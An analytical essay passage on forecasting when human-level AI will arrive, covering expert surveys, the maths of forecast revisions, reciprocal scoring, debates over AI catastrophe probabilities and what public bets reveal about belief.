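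The expert date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during those fourteen months. But AI Impacts also changed its sample, which it drew from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023. Researchers at the four added venues may already have had different views.

The move from 2047 to 2042 is easier to interpret, since both surveys drew on six venues. But about 90% of the people invited in 2024 didn't respond, and the two surveys didn't follow the same people. Selection could bias the date in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. On the other hand, the 2024 survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies,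 which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts recruits.

To calculate these dates, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, combines the curves, and takes the year at which the combined curve reaches 50%. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the combining require judgement calls. The table has no 2016 date for occupations because *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median of individual answers (100 years, which would be 2116), and that isn't comparable with a date from a combined curve.

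### All tasks and all occupations

In every survey with comparable figures, researchers expect full automation of labor more than half a century after HLMI, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI.

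Portfolio leaves the size of the gap largely unexplained, but suggests that the different definitions and ways of asking explain part of it. One plausible reason is that "every task" makes respondents think of a very capable machine, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses, plumbers and judges and look for the job that will take longest to automate. The instructions exclude advantages that come purely from being human, but respondents may have trouble ignoring them.

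The effect is larger than any change between surveys. The same survey can be cited accurately to show that researchers expect human-level AI within a generation (2042) or that they don't (2098). The gap between the two dates has narrowed from 104 years to 56, which could mean that researchers' views are becoming more consistent, but it would also happen if they expected everything sooner.

Despite the wording effect, the surveys can still show how answers to an identical question change over time. Answers to both questions moved in the same direction in 2023 and again in 2024. But the effect means we shouldn't treat 2042 as the date researchers "really" believe, and many of them probably had no settled date in mind until AI Impacts asked.

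### Milestones that have come due

The surveys also covered narrower achievements, and a few of those dates have arrived. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. Language models were already writing decent school essays by 2023, about three years ahead of the forecast. The date for translation looks roughly right. (The 2016 respondents also expected AI to outperform truck drivers by 2027, which isn't due yet.)

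Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave each of three tasks at least a 50% chance of being done by AI without human help by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, writing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model. AI has probably done the fine-tuning task early. By the end of 2025, AI systems had passed the human expert baseline on RE-Bench, the set of open-ended machine-learning problems in the AI Digest survey. Passing that baseline isn't quite the same as completing the fine-tuning task, and nobody was assigned to resolve the AI Impacts questions, so any date for the task is approximate.

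In mathematics, the forecasts look much too slow. VentureBeat reported that the 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years (until 2045) to prove theorems fit for a top journal, and 27 years (until 2050) to solve a long-standing open problem. By August 2026, AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, though it's debatable how many of the proofs belong in a top journal. If OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations holds up, AI solved a long-standing open problem within three years of the survey.

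In 2025, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel disagreed on a similar question. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. A proof in 2026 would have surprised the more cautious quarter, but it would be consistent with a 30% forecast.

The milestones that have already happened don't, on their own, show that researchers always expect AI progress to be too slow. In 2026, a milestone forecast for 2045 can only be early or unresolved, so every such milestone that has already happened is early, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. A fair test would take every milestone whose forecast date has passed and count how many had happened by that date. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about half should have. The translation and essay milestones both happened by their forecast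 dates, but two cases are far too few to judge calibration.

### Current dates side by side

| Forecasters and date of forecast | What has to exist | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming no major disruption to science | 2042 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AI that a majority of the panel agrees is AGI | 2050, if this happens before 2100 |
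| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus crowd, July 2026 | A general AI system that passes several tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | October 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |

The Metaculus crowd moved its date later between August 2025 and July 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier, so their dates in the table are probably later than the ones they hold now. Their dates in the table are also for something narrower than human-level AI. Epoch AI put Lifland's median for AGI itself at around 2031 at the time of an earlier post.

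The LEAP dates need the most care. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the human labor. (A footnote to the same results describes a different standard, beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

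Panel members first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then gave dates assuming this happens. The median expert put this probability at 80%. If it happens, the experts gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. A headline of "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore makes the forecast sound about seven years sooner than it is, though this gap is approximate because the calculation multiplies the medians of two separate answers.

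To answer the question, panel members also have to predict what other people will say. They might expect AGI to exist in 2045 but think most of their colleagues won't acknowledge it until 2050. The institute has already had to correct one report because of this distinction. The report had presented 23% as the chance of a rapid-progress scenario by 2030, but the figure was a forecast of the share of the panel that would pick that scenario as the closest match. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would pick it, the chance of a majority doing so would be zero.

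LEAP's definition is easier to meet than HLMI's because it leaves out physical work, allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks and doesn't require AI to be cheaper than people. We would expect an easier definition to produce an earlier date, but the LEAP experts gave a later one, and they answered well over a year after the AI Impacts respondents. The difference in definitions can't explain the later date, but the surveys also differed in the people they asked and the form of the question, and either could easily shift a date by a decade.

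A looser definition does seem to make a large difference in another poll. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer is therefore about 2029 or 2030. The poll is small, but its result is a reason to be suspicious of any date for AGI given without a definition.

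### What a changed date can show

Critics often treat a revised date as an admission of error. Whether it is one depends on what was revised.

Consider the probability that HLMI will exist by the end of 2040. A coherent forecaster can't expect this probability to go up or down on average. In symbols,

$$p_{\text{today}}=\mathbb{E}\left[p_{\text{next year}}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything the forecaster might learn, weighted by how likely each possibility is. This is the principle behind Yudkowsky's complaint about the Metaculus crowd.

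The rule applies to the average revision, not to how often forecasts rise or fall. Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 40% chance by 2040, with an 80% chance that the forecast rises to 45% next year and a 20% chance that it falls to 20%. The average is $0.8\times45\%+0.2\times20\%=40\%$, which equals the current forecast. This forecaster will usually revise upwards, so several small rises in a row would not be evidence of bias.

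The median date doesn't follow the same rule. Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already. The median is the time $t$ at which the chance of still having no such AI falls to a half:

$$0.95^t=0.5,\qquad t=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.95}\approx13.5\text{ years}.$$

A year later, if nothing has happened, the same calculation again gives 13.5 years, so the median date has moved back by a year. It will keep moving back until the AI arrives. The forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything, though to an outsider they seem to keep postponing a failed prediction. When the Metaculus crowd moves its date back over a period of eleven months, up to about eleven months of the change could have this cause.

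The same forecaster's probability for a fixed date also falls a little each year. The chance of AI within 14 years is $1-0.95^{14}$, or 51.2%. After an uneventful year, 13 years remain and the chance is 48.7%. This is consistent with the rule, because there was also a 5% chance that the AI would arrive and the probability would rise to 100%, and the weighted average of the two outcomes is still 51.2%. But human-level AI has not arrived, so everyone who has checked an AI forecast so far has seen only uneventful years. We should therefore expect a slow decline in an honest record, and only a faster one suggests bias.

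A coherent forecast can still be inaccurate. Always saying that human-level AI is twenty years away implies a 3.4% chance of it arriving each year. If that had been the right probability since 1960, the chance of reaching 2025 without human-level AI would have been only about 10%. So the joke that AI is always twenty years away does count against the people who kept making that forecast, but less than it seems to.

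We can read the AI Impacts surveys in the same way. The HLMI dates were 45 years ahead in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. If each reflected a constant yearly chance, that chance rose from 1.5% to 1.8%, 2.8% and 3.8%. The model is crude, but for 2023 it gives about an 11% chance of HLMI by the end of 2027, close to the respondents' figure of 10% by 2027. On this reading, researchers became slightly more optimistic even between 2016 and 2022, when the date hardly moved. If their views had not changed, the date would have moved to 2067.

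### Telling bias from learning

All three revisions in the surveys made the date earlier. If a revision were equally likely to go either way, three in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that researchers react too slowly. New evidence is a good explanation for the large move in 2023, since AI systems had just done things that many researchers didn't expect. But researchers who react too slowly would also have moved their dates after ChatGPT, then moved them again the next year in response to the same evidence. The five-year move in 2024 is consistent with either this delayed reaction or a response to new developments.

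To tell these apart, one would need to ask the same people several times about the same event and the same fixed date. The AI Impacts surveys draw a new sample each time, so the date could change because different people answered. LEAP's fixed panel is better suited to this, though the institute would have to repeat the AGI question and ask for a probability by, say, 2040 instead of a median date. One could then check whether people who raised their forecasts in one round tended to raise them again in the next. Coherent forecasters' earlier revisions don't predict their later ones, so if revisions tend to continue in the same direction, the forecasters are probably reacting too slowly.

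As with the crowd forecasts, surveying many people wouldn't settle this quickly, because they all read the same news. Testing it would take many years, or questions on subjects where surprises in one are unrelated to surprises in another.

Overreaction shows up differently, as too much total movement. For a coherent forecaster who starts at probability $p$, the squares of all later revisions add up, on average, to no more than $p(1-p)$. Starting from 50%, that limit is 0.25. Someone who swings between 40% and 60% every three months adds 0.04 each time and passes 0.25 in under two years. A single forecaster might exceed the limit because the news was dramatic enough to justify it, but if a large group's average over many unrelated questions exceeds it, the group's members are reacting to noise.

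Another, much easier test is to ask forecasters what probability they expect to give a year from now. If it is higher than the probability they give today, they should raise today's. They could also write down in advance how much they would change their probability if, for example, an AI system finished a month-long software project without help, or benchmark scores stalled for a year. If one of these happens, anyone can compare the actual change with the one they wrote down.

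## Does short-range accuracy show whose long-range forecast to trust?

Suppose a forecaster predicted last year's benchmark scores almost exactly and now says that AGI will arrive by 2030. The benchmark record supports that date only if people who expect a different date would have forecast the benchmarks differently, and often their forecasts would have been much the same. Still, nobody can score the 2030 forecast yet, and some use of short-range records is probably unavoidable, as *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes. It lists relying on the long-range forecasts of people whose short-range forecasts are well calibrated as one way to get longer-term forecasts.

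### No visible link in the 2022 tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast both the next few years and risks to humanity by 2100, which allows a partial test. The Forecasting Research Institute divided them into quarters by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. We therefore can't learn whether to worry more or less by choosing the most accurate forecasters.

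How strong a link could this result have missed? With 169 participants, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.08, so anything beyond about 0.15 in either direction would have been significant. This excludes a strong link between risk estimates and *measured* accuracy. But measured accuracy is partly luck, which weakens any correlation with it. If $r$ is the correlation between risk estimates and real skill, and a share $s$ of the variation in scores comes from skill, we expect to observe

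$$r_{\text{observed}}=r\sqrt{s}.$$

With $s=0.25$, a real correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, which is about the smallest the tournament could detect. The 0.25 is only an illustration, but with 38 questions, several of them closely related, luck could affect the scores a lot, and the tournament could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

The accuracy score also combines forecasts about AI with forecasts about hydrogen prices and carbon capture. On the four AI outcomes, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were also more pessimistic about the long run, especially about AI. So on AI alone, the more accurate group was also more worried. I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison, because the two groups differ in so many other ways.

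A more basic limit is that the institute compared short-range accuracy with long-range *opinions*, because nobody's long-range accuracy is known yet. If the true risk lies near the middle of the participants' estimates, good forecasters might cluster around it while bad ones scatter on both sides. The correlation between accuracy and opinion would then be zero, even if short-range skill carried over very well to long-range forecasts. Once the 2030 questions resolve, the institute can test this more directly by checking whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight.

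### When a resolved question counts as evidence

A result favours one view over another only if the two views gave it different probabilities. For views $A$ and $B$ and a result $E$, Bayes' rule says

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}.$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 4, the result multiplies the odds of $A$ relative to $B$ by four. If it is 1, the result doesn't change those odds, however impressive the forecast looked.

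Some people, such as the AI forecaster Ege Erdil, expect fast progress on benchmarks but a late AGI. Suppose we start out undecided between this view and two others, and AI systems then beat a series of demanding benchmark targets. This example uses invented probabilities and treats the targets as independent once we assume a particular view.

| View | Probability at the start | Chance it gives to each target | After one target | After five targets |
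|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI, fast benchmarks | 33% | 80% | 44% | just under 50% |
| Late AGI, fast benchmarks | 33% | 80% | 44% | just under 50% |
| Late AGI, slow benchmarks | 33% | 20% | 11% | 0.05% |

Results on five targets practically rule out the third view, so the benchmarks do raise the probability of an early AGI. But the first two forecasters have identical Brier scores, and adding more targets would never separate them. This may partly explain why people with short and long timelines scored so similarly in the survey for 2025.

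The same method works for real forecasts. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of its gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the result favours the experts' forecast by a likelihood ratio of 3.7. On whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, the experts gave 9% and the superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to one. It would take about 26 independent results of that kind to balance a single "yes". People who doubt that something dramatic will happen soon can therefore be right year after year and gain very little evidence for their view each time.

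Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, so short-range results could hardly help anyone judge their long-range forecasts. These participants may have believed that the danger begins only when AI passes some threshold, in which case they would have expected unremarkable years beforehand. Or people may forecast more freely about dates when nobody will be around to check. A good short-range record is compatible with either explanation.

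### Milestones on which the views differ

Instead of waiting for long-range forecasts to resolve, people can look for earlier events on which the rival views disagree. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent) by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The institute asked them to look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview, which no single milestone is likely to settle.

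Molly Hickman, who worked at the institute before moving to Metaculus, gives an example of such a milestone in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). One person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another at 10%. Then a cyberattack using AI shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given this a 1% chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The attack favours the second person's expectations over the first's by 80 to one.

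But the first person's numbers don't fit together. Writing $C$ for catastrophe and $K$ for the cyberattack,

$$P(C)\ge P(K)\,P(C\mid K)=0.01\times0.001=\frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

Anyone who would raise their estimate to one in a thousand after the attack should have started at one in 100,000 or more, at least ten times the stated risk. In general, observing an event with probability $p$ can multiply another probability by at most $1/p$, so a 1% event can't justify a thousandfold increase. In a way, the slip helps Hickman's case, because it shows that people who write down such conditional forecasts can find a contradiction right away, without waiting for a cyberattack.

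Milestones have to be connected to what we care about. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, discuss a Metaculus question on whether machines will reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. The crowd put the probability at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Such exams would not separate the first two views in the table above, but questions about how much paid work AI completes without supervision probably would.

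### Predicting other people's forecasts

Another substitute is *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends choosing people with strong track records, dividing them into two separate groups, and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to try hard to find the truth, their best prediction of its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

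That condition is the weak point. In the paper's example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all do nothing and say zero. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one participant will always do the work, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number.

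The researchers tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked within weeks. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures, share prices and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three prize schemes. A separate group of 17 superforecasters also competed on accuracy. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the average of the people whose prizes were drawn at random. More negative values mean smaller errors.

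| Who won the prizes | Error of the central forecast | Error over the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| People drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The most accurate | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Those closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters competing on accuracy | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecast, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against the truth (p = 0.40 for the difference). It did slightly worse over the whole range (p = 0.03). It clearly beat random prizes on both measures. People spent roughly the same time on the survey under either accuracy scheme (41 versus 44 minutes).

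This is good evidence that people make an effort when they expect a reciprocal score. However, the questions resolved in less than four weeks, and anyone who made an effort could look up the latest case count or oil price. It is much less clear what forecasters could learn about AI in 2100 by trying harder. The researchers' second study came somewhat closer to that kind of question. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how eleven policies and two packages of policies would change the number of Covid deaths in the United States. Ordinary scoring was impossible because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the country did not adopt. The teams' estimates converged, and the researchers judge that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight.

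Convergence is reassuring only if the forecasters don't share a mistake. Suppose the truth is $\theta$, but the other group's median will be $\theta+b$ because everyone makes the same error $b$. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, a forecaster who reports the truth loses $b^2$ and one who repeats the error loses nothing. Someone who foresaw the jump in MATH scores in 2022 would have done better under this rule by predicting a low score, since nearly everyone else did. Karger, Monrad and colleagues address the case where only a few people know a fact. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%. Their answer doesn't help when everybody has read the same articles and drawn the same wrong conclusion.

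Copying is another problem. The 2022 tournament rewarded long-range forecasts in this way, and its medians are now public. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in a future tournament could submit slightly adjusted versions of those medians, so the forecasts might agree more closely even if no one had learned anything.

Reciprocal scoring is more convincing as a test of whether people understand those who disagree with them. In 2022 the participants most worried about AI overestimated how high other people's long-range risk estimates were. Researchers could identify this error without waiting until 2100, but a person can misjudge other people's opinions and still be right about AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose such measures in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, and would also use them to judge questions and explanations.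 They think gains that extend only one to five years ahead could still be worthwhile.

### Questions settled by a panel

A panel can also settle a question later, when the outcome is too vague for a fixed test. LEAP, the institute's panel of experts and superforecasters, took this approach with three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked members what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute at first reported as a probability.

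The institute corrected its report and its announcement after two readers objected. It scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average share that a member expects:

$$\text{expected share}=p\,a+(1-p)\,b,$$

where $p$ is the member's probability of rapid progress, $a$ is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and $b$ is the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't. With $p=20\%$, $a=85\%$ and $b=10\%$, the answer is 25%. Someone who gives rapid progress no chance at all, but expects a quarter of the panel to see it regardless, also answers 25%.

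The expected share equals the probability if the panel will be unanimous and correct, which is a strong assumption. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One of the report's authors said some people thought this scenario had already happened, while one of the critics put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 below 0.1%. People who disagree this much about what AI can do now may well disagree in 2030 about what it can do then.

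Correcting the description could not fix the answers. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably misread it too, so the 23% may mix forecasts of a vote with forecasts of AI. The institute's researchers had a reasonable defence of the design. If they had asked only for the chance of rapid progress, nobody could have scored the answers, because people might still disagree in 2030 about whether it had happened. One critic suggested asking members for both their own probability and the share of the panel that would agree in each case. That would lengthen an already long survey, but it would give readers the probability they want and researchers an answer they can score.

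### Are probabilities of catastrophe any use to governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of well-chosen milestones but object to governments acting on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI extinction risk.

One way to estimate the risk of extinction from AI is to count similar past cases, as a car insurer does, but nothing in the past is similar enough. Another is to calculate from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids by observing thousands of small impacts and using physics to extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at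 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the forecaster's expertise does. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. The median was one in 15 million when the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and listed familiar rare events for comparison.

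Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not a reason to trust a forecaster's judgement about tiny risks, because ordinary scores can't reveal a habit of exaggerating them. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better using the log score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

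I think this overstates the difficulty. The calculation gives the two forecasters different questions, so most of the gap between their scores is luck. If they answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 questions would be enough for the log score. Checking only forecasts of rare events takes far fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, either the forecaster exaggerates or something with a probability of $0.99^{300}$, about 5%, has occurred. The main obstacle is that nobody can collect 300 independent events that resemble an AI catastrophe, which brings us back to the first objection, the strongest of the three.

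Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the log score pushes uncertain forecasters towards the high end of their range, because a forecast of zero scores so badly if the event happens. But if someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%, the right forecast is the average, about 5%. That forecast also has the best expected log score, as they acknowledge in a footnote. It looks close to the high end because the low end adds almost nothing to the average.

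Hickman replies that governments can't avoid estimating the risk, because deciding to do nothing also depends on how large they think it is. Words such as "negligible" only make the estimate harder to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a forecast. A reader of their essay made a similar point: if the uncertainty is as great as they say, they should also be less confident that restrictions are a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a principle about government rather than probability, so people can accept the statistical argument without accepting the principle.

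Hickman is less persuasive on whether the numbers are informative. She cites Metaculus' forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. That was a useful warning, but the question would resolve within about a year, and forecasters could watch troop movements. The example shows that good forecasters can deal with an event that has few precedents, but it doesn't show that they can tell a 0.4% risk over eight decades from a 3% one.

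Both sides might agree to ask first whether their disagreement affects the decision. Suppose a government considers a safety measure worth adopting whenever the risk is above 0.1%. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert both put the risk above that threshold, so either estimate would justify the measure. If the threshold were 2%, the decision would depend on which group the government believed, and the groups' records on short-range questions give very little help in choosing between them.

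## What does a public bet show about its makers' beliefs?

When two people disagree about the future and neither has a track record that would settle the matter, they can bet. The bet usually shows only that one of them puts an event's probability above a certain figure and the other puts it below. Even that can be misleading if either has another reason to bet.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Most public bets are modelled on a 1980 bet about metal prices between the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich thought that population growth would deplete the planet's resources and make them much more expensive. Simon thought that high prices would lead people to find new supplies and substitutes, which would bring prices down again. Simon invited Ehrlich to choose any raw materials, and Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put $200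 on each. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more in September 1990 than in September 1980, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576, as Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) recounts.

Simon's admirers have cited the cheque ever since as proof that resources aren't running out, but he might have lost in another decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed the bet over all 98 ten-year intervals between 1900 and 2007, and Ehrlich would have won 61% of them. Our World in Data took each metal separately, decade by decade, and found a roughly even split. (The two results hardly conflict. The 98 intervals overlap so much that they contain only about ten separate decades, and a fair coin often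 lands heads six times in ten.)

This objection weakens the bet as evidence, but it doesn't help Ehrlich much, because he had predicted a steep rise. Over more than a century the prices of the five metals have gone up and down without much of a trend, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. If prices have no trend, Ehrlich would win about half of all decades by luck. Suppose he would have won four decades in five if his theory had been right. Then a single loss favours trendless prices over his theory by 50% to 20%, or 2.5 to one, which is some evidence but far from proof. Simon always admitted that he could lose, according to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet*.

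The payment also depended on how far prices moved, so neither man needed to have a probability in mind. The bet made sense for Ehrlich if he expected the basket's price to rise on average, whether by 1% or by 500%. Simon could win at most $1,000, if the metals became worthless, but his possible losses had no limit.

The bet didn't settle the argument. Ehrlich later admitted that he hadn't known enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how markets drive commodity prices down, according to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), a tribute by a friend. But he kept his wider view. He and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004, such as carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and the number of plant and animal species. Simon refused because he thought the trends had too little to do with human welfare. The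 bet they had agreed on was about metals, which neither side cared about very much.

### What the odds imply

Most bets about AI pay a fixed sum if something happens. Suppose that a bettor stakes $S$ to win $W$ and believes the event has probability $p$. The average profit is

$$pW-(1-p)S,$$

which is positive only if

$$p>\frac{S}{S+W}.$$

The fraction on the right is the bet's *implied probability*, the probability at which the bettor breaks even. The opponent risks $W$ to win $S$, and profits on average only if $p$ is below the implied probability. So if both are betting to make money, the odds show that the bettor's estimate of $p$ is above the implied probability and the opponent's is below it, but not by how much.

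In 2012 the election forecaster Nate Silver offered the television host Joe Scarborough an even-money bet of $1,000 that Barack Obama would be re-elected, with the winnings going to the Red Cross. A bet at those odds breaks even if the probability of winning is 50%, so Silver could have offered it whether he thought Obama's chance was 51% or 99%. His model gave Obama about 74% at first and 81% a few days later, according to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*. Offering four-to-one odds on Obama would have suggested that Silver put the probability at 80% or higher.

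The economist Alex Tabarrok suggested a way to get closer to the exact number. In Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), he argued that Silver should be willing to take either side of a bet at the odds his model implied, with a coin flip deciding which. The New York Times, which published Silver's forecasts, had worried that a bet would give him a stake in the result. Tabarrok replied that the paper could bet part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which only after the election.

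There is a catch in the coin toss. Say Silver announces a probability $q$ and the two sides put up $1 between them, so that the Obama side stakes $q$ to win $1-q$. If a coin picks his side, his average profit is zero whatever he believes, because each side gains exactly what the other loses. Agreeing to the toss therefore proves nothing about a person who cares only about average profit. The size of his gains and losses does depend on his forecast, though. He wins or loses $1-q$ if Obama wins, and $q$ if Obama loses, so the variance of his profit is

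$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2.$$

This is the expected Brier score, which is lowest when $q=p$. Tabarrok's scheme would therefore reward an honest forecast only from someone who dislikes risk. Letting the critic choose the side is simpler. If Silver announced 80% while believing 60%, the critic could give him the Obama side, on which he would expect to lose 20 cents per dollar in the pot.

### Which parts of a bet need money?

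A bet does several jobs at once, and people can do some of them for nothing.

| What a bet does | Can people do it without money? | What money adds |
|---|---|---|
| Commits both sides to a definition and a date | Yes, by writing the terms down | A reason to read the terms closely |
| Makes it costly to back out (a *commitment device*) | Partly, if they care about their reputations | A debt that the winner can claim |
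| Signals confidence at a price | Only if a wrong answer costs them something else | A price that readers can compare with the claim |
| Leaves a record | Yes | A payment, which is harder to forget |

Writing down precise terms may be the most valuable part of a bet. An Econlib reader who bets trivial sums with friends reports that they often discover they don't disagree when they try to do this. Two people who argue about whether AI will "transform the economy" could learn the same thing in an afternoon, before staking any money.

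Tabarrok thinks money matters too, because a bet costs people who are bluffing more than it costs people who know what they're talking about, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he adds that even small bets change what people say by making them think harder and speak more precisely. The experiment on reciprocal scoring gives this some support, since people forecast better when their prizes depended on accuracy than when the prizes were random. However, the participants could not lose money, and someone else had already made their questions precise.

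Losing a bet may not change the loser's mind. The economist David Henderson, who won a bet about inflation, listed three aims for betting in an Econlib post (2012): to test his own understanding, to make the other side reconsider, and to have fun and make money. He thought the second was usually the most doubtful. His opponent joked that the lesson was to avoid betting against someone who had been studying the Federal Reserve since before he was born.

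### Hedges, risk and publicity

The formula for implied probability assumes that bettors care about money and that a dollar is worth the same to them whatever happens. Two bets that the economics blogger Noah Smith made for pizza dinners show how badly these assumptions can fail. He bet the economist Brad DeLong, who gave him odds of 50 to one, that US inflation would exceed 5% by July 2015. Anyone who saw only this bet would infer that Smith put the chance of high inflation above $1/51$, or about 2%, but he had also taken the opposite side with Patrick Chovanec, at 25 to one.

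| Result | From DeLong | From Chovanec | Smith's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation exceeds 5% | +50 | −25 | +25 |
| It does not | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Smith couldn't lose, so his bets reveal nothing about what he expected, as he pointed out in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). But if DeLong and Chovanec were betting to win, their bets show that DeLong put the chance below 2% and Chovanec put it above $1/26$, or about 4%.

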